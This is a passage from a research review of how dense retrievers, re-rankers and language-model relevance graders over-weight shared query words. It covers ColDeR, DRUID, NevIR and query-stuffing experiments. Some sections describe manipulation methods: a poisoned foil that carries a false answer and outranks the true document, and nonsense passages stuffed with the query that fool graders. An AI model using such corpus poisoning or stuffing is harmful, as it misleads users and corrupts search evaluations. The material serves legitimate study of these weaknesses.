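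For each query, they subtracted the retriever's score for the second document from its score for the first, and summarized the 250 differences with a paired t-statistic:

$$t=\frac{\bar{\delta}}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{\delta}$ is the average difference, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of queries. A positive $t$ means the retriever scores the first document higher on average. With 250 queries, a $t$ above about 1.97 or below about $-1.97$ is statistically significant at the 5% level.

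The $t$ statistic measures how consistent a preference is, but it also grows with the number of queries. With 1,000 queries instead of 250, the same preference would give twice the $t$. Dividing $t$ by $\sqrt{250}$, or 15.8, removes the effect of query count and gives the average difference in standard deviations.

### How strongly retrievers prefer the same name

Re-DocRED lists several names for many of its subjects. One query is about when the architect Seyhun was born. The first document begins with "Seyhun" and the second with "Houshang Seyhoun", another name for him, and both give his date of birth. The table gives t-statistics comparing documents that use the query's form of the name with those that use the other form.

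| Retriever | Short name in the query | Long name in the query |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 13.3 | 19.2 |
| COCO-DR | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| RetroMAE | 13.7 | 21.9 |
| Contriever MSMARCO | 14.3 | 21.1 |
| Dragon+ | 16.6 | 21.0 |
| Dragon RoBERTa | 17.2 | 21.6 |

All six retrievers strongly preferred the matching name. The preference reversed when the query used the long name, so a general bias toward short names cannot explain it. Long names have more tokens to match, which probably accounts for some of the higher figures in the last column. For that reason, Fayyaz and colleagues used the short-name results to compare biases.

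In the short-name column, the average differences range from 0.84 to 1.09 standard deviations. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, the retrievers gave the document with the matching name the higher score in about 80% to 86% of the pairs. This strong tendency does not show that a search would miss the other document, which might still outrank everything else in the collection.

Before designing the tests, Fayyaz and colleagues informally inspected 60 retrieval errors, using a method that divides a retriever's score among pairs of query and document tokens. Literal matching was a factor in 11 errors, including a failure to match "esteban gomez" with "estevao gomes". Long documents were a factor in 33. The sample is small and some errors had more than one cause, but it suggests that differences in wording cause some missed matches but are not the main cause.

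The answer test is closer to the problem of false matches, because both documents name the subject but only one answers the query. The two Dragon retrievers preferred the document with the answer most consistently. Contriever, which was not trained on labelled searches, preferred the document without the answer on average. Even the better retrievers often had a weaker preference for the answer than for a short document or a matching name.

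### Combining the biases

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined several of these features into a harder test. One document, the foil, states the subject's name twice, followed by a sentence that names the subject again but does not contain the answer. For the query "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", the foil repeats the game's title and mentions its mixed reviews. The other document names the publisher, but the evidence sentence is placed between two copies of the same four unrelated sentences, in this case about a town in Nigeria.

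The next table gives the share of pairs in which each retriever preferred the document with the answer. Guessing would give 50%. For comparison, the last column gives the nDCG@10 scores of six of the retrievers on Natural Questions, an ordinary benchmark in which they search about 2.7 million passages for answers. nDCG@10 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten results.

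| Retriever | Chose the answer over the foil | Natural Questions, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.4% | 0.25 |
| RetroMAE | 0.4% | 0.48 |
| Contriever MSMARCO | 0.8% | 0.50 |
| Dragon RoBERTa | 0.8% | 0.55 |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% | 0.54 |
| COCO-DR | 2.4% | 0.50 |
| ColBERTv2 | 7.6% | Not given |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% | Not given |

The lowest score corresponds to one correct pair out of 250, and the highest to 20. Even retrievers that scored well on the ordinary benchmark did poorly on these pairs.

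These figures measure more than the lexical overlap shortcut. The foil mentions the name three times rather than once, is much shorter, and has its mentions at the start. Both documents contain the name, so mainly these other features separate them. Keyword matching with BM25 would usually prefer the foil too, because its formula rewards repetition and penalizes length.

The test is also harsh because a single embedding has to represent all nine sentences in the document with the answer, and eight of them are about something else. It is somewhat reasonable to give a document mostly about a Nigerian town a low score for a question about a video game. Splitting documents into short passages before embedding them would make such cases less common. The result is still a reason for caution with long passages in which only one sentence matters.

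Fayyaz and colleagues measured the effect on answers by giving two models from 2024 one document at a time. They also made a poisoned version of the foil by adding a sentence with a false answer.

| Model | No document | Document with the answer | Foil | Poisoned foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 93.6% | 62.8% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.0% | 88.0% | 44.0% | 32.0% |

GPT-4o scored only two points lower with the foil than with no document. It lost more, about 31 points, from not having the document with the answer. With the poisoned foil, it scored 34 points lower than with no document. Five of the six retrievers preferred the poisoned foil to the document with the answer in every pair, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of pairs. Anyone who can add a page to a collection could exploit this. However, a working system would usually supply several passages, and a re-ranker might rank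 the foil lower.

### Why contrastive training can reward word matching

Most dense retrievers learn by contrastive training, which teaches them to score a relevant document above irrelevant ones. Some also learn by distillation, imitating another model's judgments, as *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) describes. If that other model relies on shared words, the retriever may well learn to do the same.

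Contriever is an example of how contrastive training can favor the shortcut. It is trained without labelled searches, using segments of the same document as a matching pair and other texts in the batch as irrelevant examples. Two segments of an article about Leonessa will probably both contain "Leonessa", while a random text almost never will. Matching the name is enough to solve most of these examples, and none require the model to recognize an answer.

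As in the earlier example, easy negatives produce almost no loss. With the same weights, a relevant passage at a cosine of 0.8 and 100 unrelated ones at 0.3 give a loss of only about 0.005. Adding one irrelevant passage that repeats the query's words and has a cosine of 0.78 raises the loss to 0.52, nearly all of it from that passage. Since the relevant passage repeats the same words, the model can reduce this loss only by finding some other difference between the two passages.

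This is the argument for hard negatives, and it also shows why their content matters. A hard negative about a different person teaches the model to compare names. To learn the difference between "inside" and "outside", the model needs negatives that differ from the positive only in that word.

Training on labelled searches alone does not seem to fix the problem. Contriever MSMARCO is Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, a large set of queries with labelled passages. The extra training doubled its score on the Natural Questions, from 0.25 to 0.50. But its t-statistic for literal matching rose from 13.3 to 14.3, and it got only one more pair right in the combined test. Queries and passages in such data presumably also share many words, so literal matching still helps the model find the right passage during training.

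### Have hard negatives been shown to help?

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a retriever with and without high-overlap negatives and then tests it on ColDeR. The nearest evidence comes from related problems.

*LANE* (2025) deals with word senses, where a model must identify what a marked word means in its sentence. Models tend to rely on the rest of the sentence, so LANE creates negatives that replace only the marked word, which makes the surrounding words no help. This consistently improved word representations. The negatives closely resemble the SugarCrepe++ distractors that replace one attribute, so the method is promising for sentence embeddings, although the gains were on word-sense tasks and not on search.

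Work on position bias offers better evidence that training data can reduce a retriever's bias. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) fine-tuned eight retrievers with different designs on data that controlled where in a passage the answer appeared. The retrievers came to favor whichever position the data favored. Balanced data reduced their sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%, while their average search performance remained competitive. The same approach could work for wording, for example by pairing queries that use a short name with passages that use the long one, but nobody appears to have tested this. The position experiments also did not cover training with hard negatives.

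### Retrievers trained for reasoning

ReasonIR-8B, released in 2025, is a retriever trained for queries whose relevant documents take some reasoning to recognize. BRIGHT is a benchmark of such queries. *GEM* (2026) reports these average scores on it, with nDCG@10 multiplied by 100:

| Retriever | BRIGHT |
|---|---|
| Contriever | 11.1 |
| BM25 | 14.8 |
| Embedding model built on Qwen3-4B, contrastive training only | 21.4 |
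| ReasonIR-8B | 24.4 |

ReasonIR-8B scored well above keyword matching, and Contriever scored below it. But a model half the size of ReasonIR-8B, trained only with a contrastive loss, scored within three points of it. Much of the progress since Contriever may therefore come from larger and better base models rather than training for reasoning.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which tests search on difficult questions written for research agents, supports this. When the whole question served as the query, BM25 placed only 1.2% of the needed evidence documents in its top five results. ReasonIR-8B found 12.2%, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general-purpose model of the same size, found 14.5%. Smaller models in the Qwen3 family found 9.8% and 6.2%, so size clearly helped. These retrievers evidently do much more than match words. But Qwen3-Embedding-8B is also one of the two embedding models that did poorly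 on attributes and relations in the triplet test, so a retriever that is good at finding the right topic without shared words can still be poor at distinguishing two sentences that share nearly all their words.

ReasonIR-8B scored 8.0% in ColDeR's combined test, the best of the eight retrievers, but ColBERTv2, an older model, scored 7.6%. Training for reasoning had little effect on that weakness.

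*Fact or Facsimile?* (2025) offers further, though weak, evidence that newer retrievers, including ReasonIR-8B, rely on superficial similarity. It compared the scores that retrievers gave to correct completions of factual questions. For ReasonIR-8B, these averaged 0.479 on the questions it got right and 0.453 on those it got wrong, and other retrievers showed the same pattern. But if a retriever gets a question right when the correct completion has the highest score, correct completions will tend to score higher on those questions however the retriever computes its scores.

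ColDeR results for 2026 retrievers would be more conclusive, but there appear to be none. The main 2026 follow-up changed the queries but used retrievers from 2021 to 2023.

### Changing the query

Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, tested whether a language model could reduce the biases by changing the query before the search. They used 200 ColDeR pairs for each of four biases (brevity, literal matching, position and repetition) and six retrievers, which gives 24 combinations. Gemma 3 12B altered the queries in one of three main ways:

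- Rewriting: it reworded the query.
- HyDE: it wrote a passage that might answer the query, and the system searched with that passage instead.
- Query2Doc: it wrote a similar passage, and the system added it to the original query.

| Query | Average size of t | Significant biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.72 | 21 of 24 |
| Rewritten | 4.02 | 13 of 24 |
| HyDE | 6.95 | 20 of 24 |
| Query2Doc | 6.15 | 16 of 24 |

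Rewriting appears to be the most effective method by a clear margin, with a reduction of 54%. For literal matching, the average reduction across all the methods was 39%, which makes sense because a longer or differently worded query gives any one exact match less influence.

But the t-statistic can fall either because the average difference between the two documents' scores shrinks or because the differences become more variable. If the standard deviation of the differences doubles, $t$ halves even when the retriever's average preference is unchanged. Goyal and colleagues found that rewriting lowered $t$ mainly by making the scores more variable. The smaller reductions from HyDE and Query2Doc came from a weaker link between the scores and the biased features, so they may matter more than the larger reduction from rewriting.

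Rewriting the query also failed when several biases occurred together, as they do in the foil documents. This would make sense if the problem lies partly in the document embeddings. These are usually computed before any query arrives, so a rewritten query cannot restore a detail that the embedding of a long document has lost.

### Keeping a vector for every token

ColBERTv2 avoids some of that loss because it stores a separate vector for each token and compares the query's tokens with the document's, so one relevant sentence doesn't have to share a single vector with eight irrelevant ones. This may be why it did better in the combined test than the six retrievers with one vector per document. Only ColBERTv2 and ReasonIR-8B scored above 3%. ColBERTv2 still chose the foil more than nine times out of ten, since a repeated name still matches well when each token has its own vector.

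The idea has worked better when the main difficulty is finding a detail in a long text. *Beyond the Final Embedding* (2026) added token-level evidence to Qwen3-Embedding-4B and raised its recall in the top ten results on LongMemEval, a test of conversational memory, from 59.2% to 95.9%. Storing a vector for every token, as ColBERTv2 does, requires extra computation and storage, which Fayyaz and colleagues consider a particular problem for long documents.

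## Re-rankers compared with keyword matching

Many re-rankers are cross-encoders, models that process the query and a passage together. A cross-encoder could therefore detect that birds, not dogs, eat the grapes in the vineyard passage, or connect "canines" with "dogs". Developers add the extra re-ranking step because they expect it to correct the errors of keyword matching.

Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Re-rankers are Fooled by Lexical Similarities*, tested this expectation by comparing six re-rankers with BM25. Four are dedicated ranking models: one from Cohere, one called BGE, and two from Jina (turbo and base). The other two are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which received numbered passages in a prompt and wrote out the numbers in order of relevance. The three datasets differ a lot:

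| Dataset | Queries | Passages per query | Correct passages per query | Type of query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Natural Questions) | 3,759 | 16 | 1 | Search-engine questions, with passages from a Wikipedia page |
| LitQA2 | 124 | 145 | 1 | Biomedical questions, with passages from a research paper |
| DRUID | 875 | 4 | 2 | Fact-checked claims, with passages from the web |

The passage counts for NQ, LitQA2 and DRUID are averages. In DRUID, a passage is correct if it contains enough information to confirm or refute the claim. For the claim that WikiLeaks has published the first list of "black money" holders in Swiss banks, a passage stating that WikiLeaks never published such a list is correct. A 2011 news report about a second list, which Germany was going to share, is incorrect, although it also mentions black money and Swiss banks.

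### Measuring agreement with BM25

The main measure is precision at 1, the share of queries for which the top-ranked passage is correct. Hagström and colleagues also measured how well each re-ranker's first choice agreed with BM25, and subtracted that agreement from the re-ranker's precision at 1. A negative difference means the re-ranker agreed more with BM25 than with the correct labels.

To find out where the errors occur, they gave each query a separation score:

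$$D=\max_{p\in C}\text{BM25}(q,p)-\max_{p\in I}\text{BM25}(q,p)$$

Here $q$ is the query, $C$ is the set of correct passages and $I$ is the set of incorrect ones. If $D$ is negative, BM25 gets the query wrong by scoring an incorrect passage highest. For "can dogs eat grapes", the correct kidney and canine passages scored 5.79 and 0, and the incorrect vineyard passage scored 6.27. So $D$ is 5.79 − 6.27, or −0.48. Without the kidney passage, $D$ would be −6.27.

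### Where the re-rankers failed

On NQ, GPT-4o scored 0.85 and BM25 scored 0.46. Even if GPT-4o was right on every question that BM25 got right, it must have been right on at least 72% of the questions that BM25 got wrong, so it was clearly doing more than matching words.

On DRUID, BM25 scored 0.66 and the re-rankers scored between 0.65 and 0.73. All six re-rankers agreed more with BM25 than with the correct labels. The table separates the 20% of claims with a $D$ below −0.5 from the rest. The last two columns give accuracy minus agreement with BM25.

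| Ranker | Accuracy, low D | Accuracy, other claims | Difference, low D | Difference, other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 10% | 83% | −78 points | −7 points |
| Jina turbo | 13% | 83% | −72 points | −7 points |
| Jina base | 18% | 77% | −64 points | −9 points |
| BGE | 24% | 85% | −56 points | −5 points |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 83% | −40 points | −2 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 34% | 82% | −41 points | −2 points |
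| BM25 | 0% | 83% | – | – |

BM25 scores zero in the low group by definition, but the re-rankers could score higher. Random guessing would score at least 20% on average, because each claim has at most five passages and at least one is correct. Cohere and Jina turbo scored clearly below that, so something must have led them to prefer the wrong passages.

The same pattern appeared on the other datasets. BGE scored 0.31 on NQ questions with a $D$ below −0.5 and 0.85 on the rest. These low-$D$ questions make up about a third of the NQ questions but about two thirds of BGE's errors on NQ. On LitQA2, BGE scored 0.47 on questions with a $D$ below −0.5 and 0.92 on the rest.

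This evidence is correlational. A passage that repeats a claim's words is usually also similar to it in topic, so a re-ranker that judged only by topic could make the same errors. Some low-$D$ queries may also be hard for other reasons. In one NQ example, the correct passage is a table of Academy Award nominees, and its closest rival is a paragraph about the history of the award category. A stronger test would reword the passages while keeping their meaning, but these datasets were not designed for that.

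DRUID may also put re-rankers at a disadvantage. Its creators used Cohere's re-ranker to select the passages, so a language model had already selected the incorrect ones. DRUID is therefore useful for finding hard cases, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often re-rankers fail in ordinary search.

### Adding titles and explaining the task

Hagström and colleagues added the page title to the start of each passage, which helped mainly on NQ. One NQ question asks for the real names of the cast of an Indian television series. The correct passage is a cast list that never mentions the series, while an incorrect passage gives its full name. All the candidates come from the same Wikipedia page, so adding the title gives them the same extra words and removes the advantage of passages that happen to name the subject.

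On DRUID, changing the prompt helped GPT-4o more. The query originally contained only the claim. Adding the question "Is the following claim accurate?" and the claimant's name raised GPT-4o's score from 0.73 to 0.83, eliminating more than a third of its errors.

This suggests that GPT-4o had partly misunderstood the task. Given only a claim, a model could reasonably look for text that resembles it, such as a passage that repeats the claim. If GPT-4o had been unable to ignore shared words, a short instruction should not have helped this much. But the new prompt also added the claimant's name, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from explaining the task. GPT-4o still chose an incorrect passage for 17% of the claims.

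### What happens inside a re-ranker

Experiments on a model's internals can provide more direct evidence. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, studied a small cross-encoder called MiniLM. They made slightly different versions of a document, for example by adding "Quebec" or "Toronto" to the end of "Quebec is a small city in Canada." They then copied internal values from the model's run on one version into its run on another to find which parts of the network changed the score.

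The same four attention heads (components that pass information between words) had the largest direct effect on the score for both exact and similar words. Heads earlier in the network did the matching. When Lu and colleagues disabled 13 of these, the average score of documents with an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4. The model also stored a measure of each word's rarity, and editing it changed how much that word counted.

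A simple formula built from these parts had a median correlation of 0.84 with the model's scores across groups of queries from 12 datasets, compared with 0.46 for BM25. This is good evidence that MiniLM computes something like BM25 with partial credit for similar words. Such a method could find the canine passage but would still give the vineyard passage full credit for "dogs", "eat" and "grapes". However, the formula leaves about 30% of the variation in scores unexplained, and larger re-rankers may work differently.

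If a re-ranker weights words as BM25 does, adjusting those weights might help. *ReAttn* (2026) does this for re-rankers that score passages by the model's attention to their words. It gives less weight to words that occur in many of the candidate passages, since such words do little to distinguish one passage from another. In examples from a fact-checking dataset, this lowered the scores of distractors that shared common words with the query.

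Other experiments show that language models don't simply reproduce BM25's ranking. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (Arat and Sefer, 2026) had three models rank the same sets of eight news articles in shuffled order. It compared their rankings with BM25's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.33 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.41 for GPT-5-mini. But the articles in each set were on the same topic and had no relevance labels, so some of the disagreement could be error by the language models.

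### Passages that differ only in a negation

NevIR is a diagnostic set in which word overlap barely helps. Each item has two nearly identical passages that differ in a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked", and two queries, one for each passage. A model must rank the right passage first for both queries, so guessing scores 25%. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof et al., 2025) tested many newer models, including three that Hagström and colleagues had used. *Rank1* (Weller, Ricci et al., 2025) added tests of re-rankers that write out their reasoning before scoring a passage.

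| Model | Reasons first? | Both queries right |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (keyword matching) | No | 2.0% |
| RankLLaMA-7B | No | 31.6% |
| BGE v2-m3 | No | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 64.1% |
| Jina base | No | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | No | 70.1% |
| Rank1-32B | Yes | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 77.3% |

Keyword matching scores far below chance on NevIR because it usually puts the same passage first for both queries. The better re-rankers clearly use more than shared words. But NevIR doesn't test what happens when word overlap favors the wrong passage. Jina base did well on NevIR but was the weakest re-ranker on DRUID.

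Training on NevIR can also make a model worse at ordinary search. It raised the NevIR score of MonoT5-base, a cross-encoder, from 34.9% to 71.3%, but the model's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on MS MARCO was then only 0.16. MRR averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, so higher is better. When van den Elsen and colleagues chose the training checkpoint by its results on both datasets, the model scored 71.6% on NevIR and had an MRR of 0.30 on MS MARCO. After similar training, a dense retriever began to favor passages about the wrong famous people. A search system still needs to match names, so training it to ignore shared words altogether would be a mistake.

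### Low overlap and misleading passages

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) measures more directly how performance depends on overlap. It tests how well BM25 and the language model Gemma-4-26B find the passage that supports a given answer. The figures show how often each ranked a correct passage first.

| Overlap between answer and passage | BM25 | Gemma-4-26B |
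|---|---|---|
| Higher half | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Lower half | 49.4% | 63.5% |
| Lowest quarter | 29.9% | 52.9% |

Gemma's advantage came entirely from the low-overlap half, as expected of a model that can recognize paraphrases. But its accuracy was also 25 points lower on that half than on the high-overlap half. Low-overlap passages may be harder for any reader to match, so the drop doesn't prove that Gemma relied on shared words.

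Re-rankers can also make the opposite error and give too little weight to useful words, such as rare terms, which can be the best available evidence of relevance in specialized fields. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) tested 1,656 biological statements, for which BM25 had an MRR of 0.593. A large re-ranker, BGE-Gemma, raised this by 11.4 points, but a small MiniLM re-ranker lowered it. For the query "DymA localizes to the phagosome and the cleavage furrow", BM25 ranked the right article second and MiniLM ranked it 60th.

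In *SciRerankBench*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2025) tested 13 re-rankers on scientific questions. For each question, they mixed 90 candidate passages with ten misleading ones that were close to the question in meaning but lacked the answer. Cross-encoders did best. ColBERT, which encodes the query and passage separately, placed only 45% of the relevant passages in its top ten. Misleading passages still reached the top after re-ranking. However, Chen and colleagues selected these passages by embedding similarity, so the test covers topical closeness as well as shared words.

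Re-rankers also struggle with passages that support an answer only indirectly. In *Inferential Question Answering* (2026), five re-rankers improved only marginally on the retrievers' results. Fine-tuning brought small gains even when the candidates included every relevant passage.

### Does reasoning before scoring help?

The NevIR results suggest that reasoning helps, but o3-mini and GPT-4o differ in other ways too. Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*. They trained pairs of re-rankers on the same queries, passages and labels, one with written reasoning and one without, then tested them on BRIGHT, the benchmark of reasoning-heavy queries. The scores are nDCG@10 multiplied by 100.

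| Size of re-ranker | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 19.0 | 15.6 |
| 3 billion parameters | 24.6 | 23.6 |
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0 | 27.8 |

When the researchers switched off reasoning in the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it, the model's score rose to 30.8. They argue that reasoning pushes the model to a firm yes or no, so it gives almost no intermediate scores. Many passages then get nearly the same high score, even though some are more useful than others.

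The original BM25 ranking scored 27.0, and the four smaller re-rankers lowered that score. This BM25 baseline was unusually strong because its queries included reasoning written by GPT-4, while the re-rankers received only the original queries. This suggests that good search terms can matter as much as a re-ranker.

*Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter re-ranker that writes no reasoning beat a 32-billion-parameter one that does, on average across BRIGHT, after training on the same data. The two models also differ in design, so this result is weaker evidence than the comparison by Jedidi and colleagues.

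Tied scores also affected a test that put NevIR passages back into full search results. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from a ranking that combined BM25 with two other search methods. This ranking placed the right passage above its near-copy for 52.3% of queries. Re-ranking the top 20 results with BGE v2-m3 raised this to 69.8%. Qwen3-14B, which reasoned before grading each passage from 0 to 4, raised it to 77.5%.

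But Qwen gave both passages the same grade for 27% of the queries, so their order came from the original ranking. These ties accounted for 61% of the remaining errors. In a separate test with only the two passages, where ties counted as errors, Qwen scored 64.8% and BGE 70.0%. Qwen's lead in the full lists may therefore be partly due to the original ranking.

### Re-rankers from late 2026

In *Decision Models as Rerankers*, Gruber (2026) compared nine dedicated re-rankers with 19 decision models. Decision models, introduced in September 2026, answer yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions about a text by assigning probabilities to the possible answers, without generating text. On BRIGHT, BM25 had an nDCG@10 of 0.137 with the original queries. The best dedicated re-ranker raised this to 0.235 and the best decision model to 0.263. All the models reordered BM25's top 100 results, so they could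 not add relevant documents that BM25 had missed. In two of the twelve BRIGHT sets, those results included a relevant document for only 18% to 20% of queries.

Newer models can still do worse than keyword matching. In a pilot, Gruber had 12 decision models re-rank BM25's top 20 results for scientific claims from SciFact, a task similar to DRUID. BM25 alone scored 0.686. Eleven models improved on this, nine of them by at least 0.05, but the other scored 0.651.

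Gruber's yes-or-no question defined a relevant passage as one that "answers, supports or contradicts" the query, so a passage that refuted the query already counted as relevant. Five other wordings of the multiple-choice question changed two models' results by about 0.01 or less. GPT-4o's gain on DRUID was much larger, perhaps because the DRUID prompt explained a task that the claim alone had left unclear.

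Some models also relied on BM25's ranking. In the multiple-choice format, the candidates normally appeared in BM25 order. When Gruber shuffled them on SciFact, Drex Max v1.1's score fell from 0.525 to 0.180, while the score of Google's Gemini Decision 1 barely changed. A re-ranker can therefore agree with BM25 because of the order of the list, without matching any words itself. Scoring each passage separately avoids this problem, but it takes more computation for short passages because the model must process the query again for each one.

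## Language models as relevance graders: passages stuffed with query words

People use language models as relevance graders mainly because human labelling is slow. Four experts took about a month to judge 20 documents for each of 46 queries in *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026), a test collection of Brazilian legal documents. Language models are much faster and often cheap. In mid-2024, grading 4,222 passages cost $29.49 with GPT-4 and $2.63 with LLaMA3-70B, according to *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024).

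Labels also become less useful over time. Assessors usually judge only the top results of the systems that exist when they build a collection. Newer systems often return passages that nobody has judged, and a relevance grader can fill these gaps, as Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. Microsoft uses OpenAI's models to grade results for its search engine Bing, and TREC used UMBRELA, a grader built on GPT-4o, in its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation.

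Graders often use TREC's four relevance grades. The top two count as relevant when the grades are converted to yes-or-no labels. The examples below use the query "can dogs eat grapes".

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3, perfectly relevant | The passage is about the query and gives the exact answer | A warning that grapes damage dogs' kidneys |
| 2, highly relevant | It gives some answer, but unclearly or among other material | A long feeding guide that briefly warns against grapes |
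| 1, related | It is on topic but gives no answer | An article about dogs' favorite fruits that doesn't cover grapes |
| 0, irrelevant | It has nothing to do with the query | A guide to wine tours |

### Agreement with human assessors

Alaofi and colleagues had nine models grade passages for 129 queries from two TREC collections. The passages, which TREC's assessors had already graded, came from the top ten results of seven search systems. They tested each model with three prompts. In the basic prompt they asked only for a grade, in the rationale prompt they asked for an explanation first, and in the utility prompt they asked how useful the passage would be for a report.

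Two graders will agree on some passages by chance, so the study used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of passages on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the assessors on 79% of the yes-or-no labels. Labels assigned at random at the same rates would agree on 56%. Kappa is therefore (0.79 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.52. Pairs of human assessors reached similar levels in earlier studies on other collections.

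The assessors labelled 33% of the passages relevant. Most of the models were more generous:

| Grader | Prompt | Labelled relevant | "Relevant" labels that were right | "Irrelevant" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 32% | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | Rationale | 31% | 68% | 82% |
| GPT-4 | Basic | 53% | 56% | 92% |
| Claude-3 Opus | Rationale | 50% | 58% | 91% |
| Claude-3 Opus | Basic | 61% | 49% | 92% |
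| LLaMA3-70B | Basic | 63% | 49% | 94% |
| Command-R+ | Basic | 84% | 39% | 98% |

When Command-R+ labelled a passage relevant, it was right 39% of the time, barely more often than if it had labelled every passage relevant. Asking for an explanation made GPT-4 and Claude-3 Opus stricter but GPT-4o slightly more lenient.

The passages that GPT-4o wrongly accepted contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 74% for those it correctly accepted and 71% for those it correctly rejected. All nine models showed this pattern. As with the re-rankers, though, closeness to the topic could explain the errors just as well as word overlap.

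### Adding the query to nonsense

To test the cause directly, Alaofi and colleagues made 53 passages of 100 random English words, one for each query in one of the collections. They inserted the query into its passage, either whole or with its words scattered. The correct grade for every passage is 0.

With the basic prompt, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 labelled about 26% of these nonsense passages perfectly relevant when they contained the whole query. That is about 14 passages, so the margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points. GPT-4 made fewer such errors with the other two prompts, and GPT-4o was highly resistant to nonsense passages.

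GPT-4 was also fooled less often when the query's words were scattered than when the query was left intact. Both versions of a passage contain the same words, so lexical overlap alone can't explain the difference. GPT-4 may have treated the intact query as a sign that the passage was relevant, much as models in Wan and colleagues' experiments favored web pages with the question placed at the top.

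The same insertions into real but irrelevant passages led to more errors, though usually milder ones. Most of these passages received a 1, which still counts as irrelevant in yes-or-no labels but can affect measures that use all four grades.

Agreement with assessors, measured by kappa, only partly predicted how graders would do on the stuffed passages. Across all combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between kappa and average error on these passages was −0.68, so differences in kappa account for less than half of the variation in error. The basic prompt, for instance, did well on kappa but was substantially more prone to error on the stuffed passages.

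### Retrievers, re-rankers and graders on the same test

In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) applied the same kinds of insertion to five retrievers, four re-rankers and two graders. The next table shows the results of putting the query at the start of a randomly chosen passage. It lists how often the passage reached the top five results for the retriever and the re-ranker, and how often the graders gave it a 2 or 3.

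| Model | Role | Query inserted once | Query inserted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | Retriever | 1.4% | 34.0% |
| MonoT5-large | Re-ranker | 25.6% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Grader | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | Grader | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The roles aren't directly comparable, because the passage competed with the whole collection in the retriever but with only 100 candidates in the re-ranker. Still, repetition clearly helped a passage with the retriever and the re-ranker, but not with the graders. The graders used the same basic prompt that had failed with GPT-4, so the improvement probably comes from the newer model.

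GPT-4o was much less reliable when a passage was already partly relevant. When Tamber and Lin added the query to passages that GPT-4o had graded 2, it raised the grade to 3 in 46% of cases. They did not try adding other text to these passages, so some of the changes may not have been caused by the query. Still, these passages are closer to what a grader is given in practice, since search systems rarely return random text.

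They also added an unrelated sentence to the start of relevant passages. GPT-4o still gave 53.2% of these the top grade and 97.9% at least a 2. A grade of 2 is reasonable because the scale allows for an answer mixed with other material. The top grades are harder to defend, but the error is of a different kind, since the grader overlooks irrelevant text because the rest of the passage answers the query.

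Putting the query at the start of a random passage misled Llama 3.1 8B more often when the query was a claim. The model gave a grade of 2 or 3 to 25.3% of these passages for SciFact's scientific claims, compared with 0.5% for one set of ordinary search queries. A passage with an inserted claim asserts that claim, so the model may have taken the passage as support for it.

### Small graders and missed matches

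Yu and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the inserted goldfish sentences described earlier. Qwen-3-8B mostly kept its grade of 0 when the added sentence only listed the query's words. Gemma-3-4B raised its grades about as much for that sentence as for one that answered the query in other words. It also gave the top grade to most of the irrelevant passages once they contained the full query.

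When the sentence that answered the query used different words, most of the models graded the passage 1 or 2 and rarely 3. Yu and colleagues see this as a failure to recognize meaning without shared words. Their interpretation is only partly convincing, because a passage with one useful sentence and a lot of irrelevant text fits the definition of a 2. But the grades of 1 are real missed matches.

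Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, found evidence against a strong role for query words. Llama-3.1-8B accepted about 70% of a set of Wikipedia articles that search systems had ranked highly but human assessors had judged irrelevant. Its estimated probability of relevance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the articles' BM25 scores. However, because these articles all ranked highly, most of them probably contained many query words, and a correlation within such a similar group can understate the effect of those words.

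In the same tests, GPT-4o mini had the opposite problem. It accepted fewer than 20% of the highly ranked irrelevant articles, but it also accepted only 57% to 64% of the relevant ones. A grader can therefore look resistant to false matches partly because it rejects too many articles overall.

### The query in eight languages

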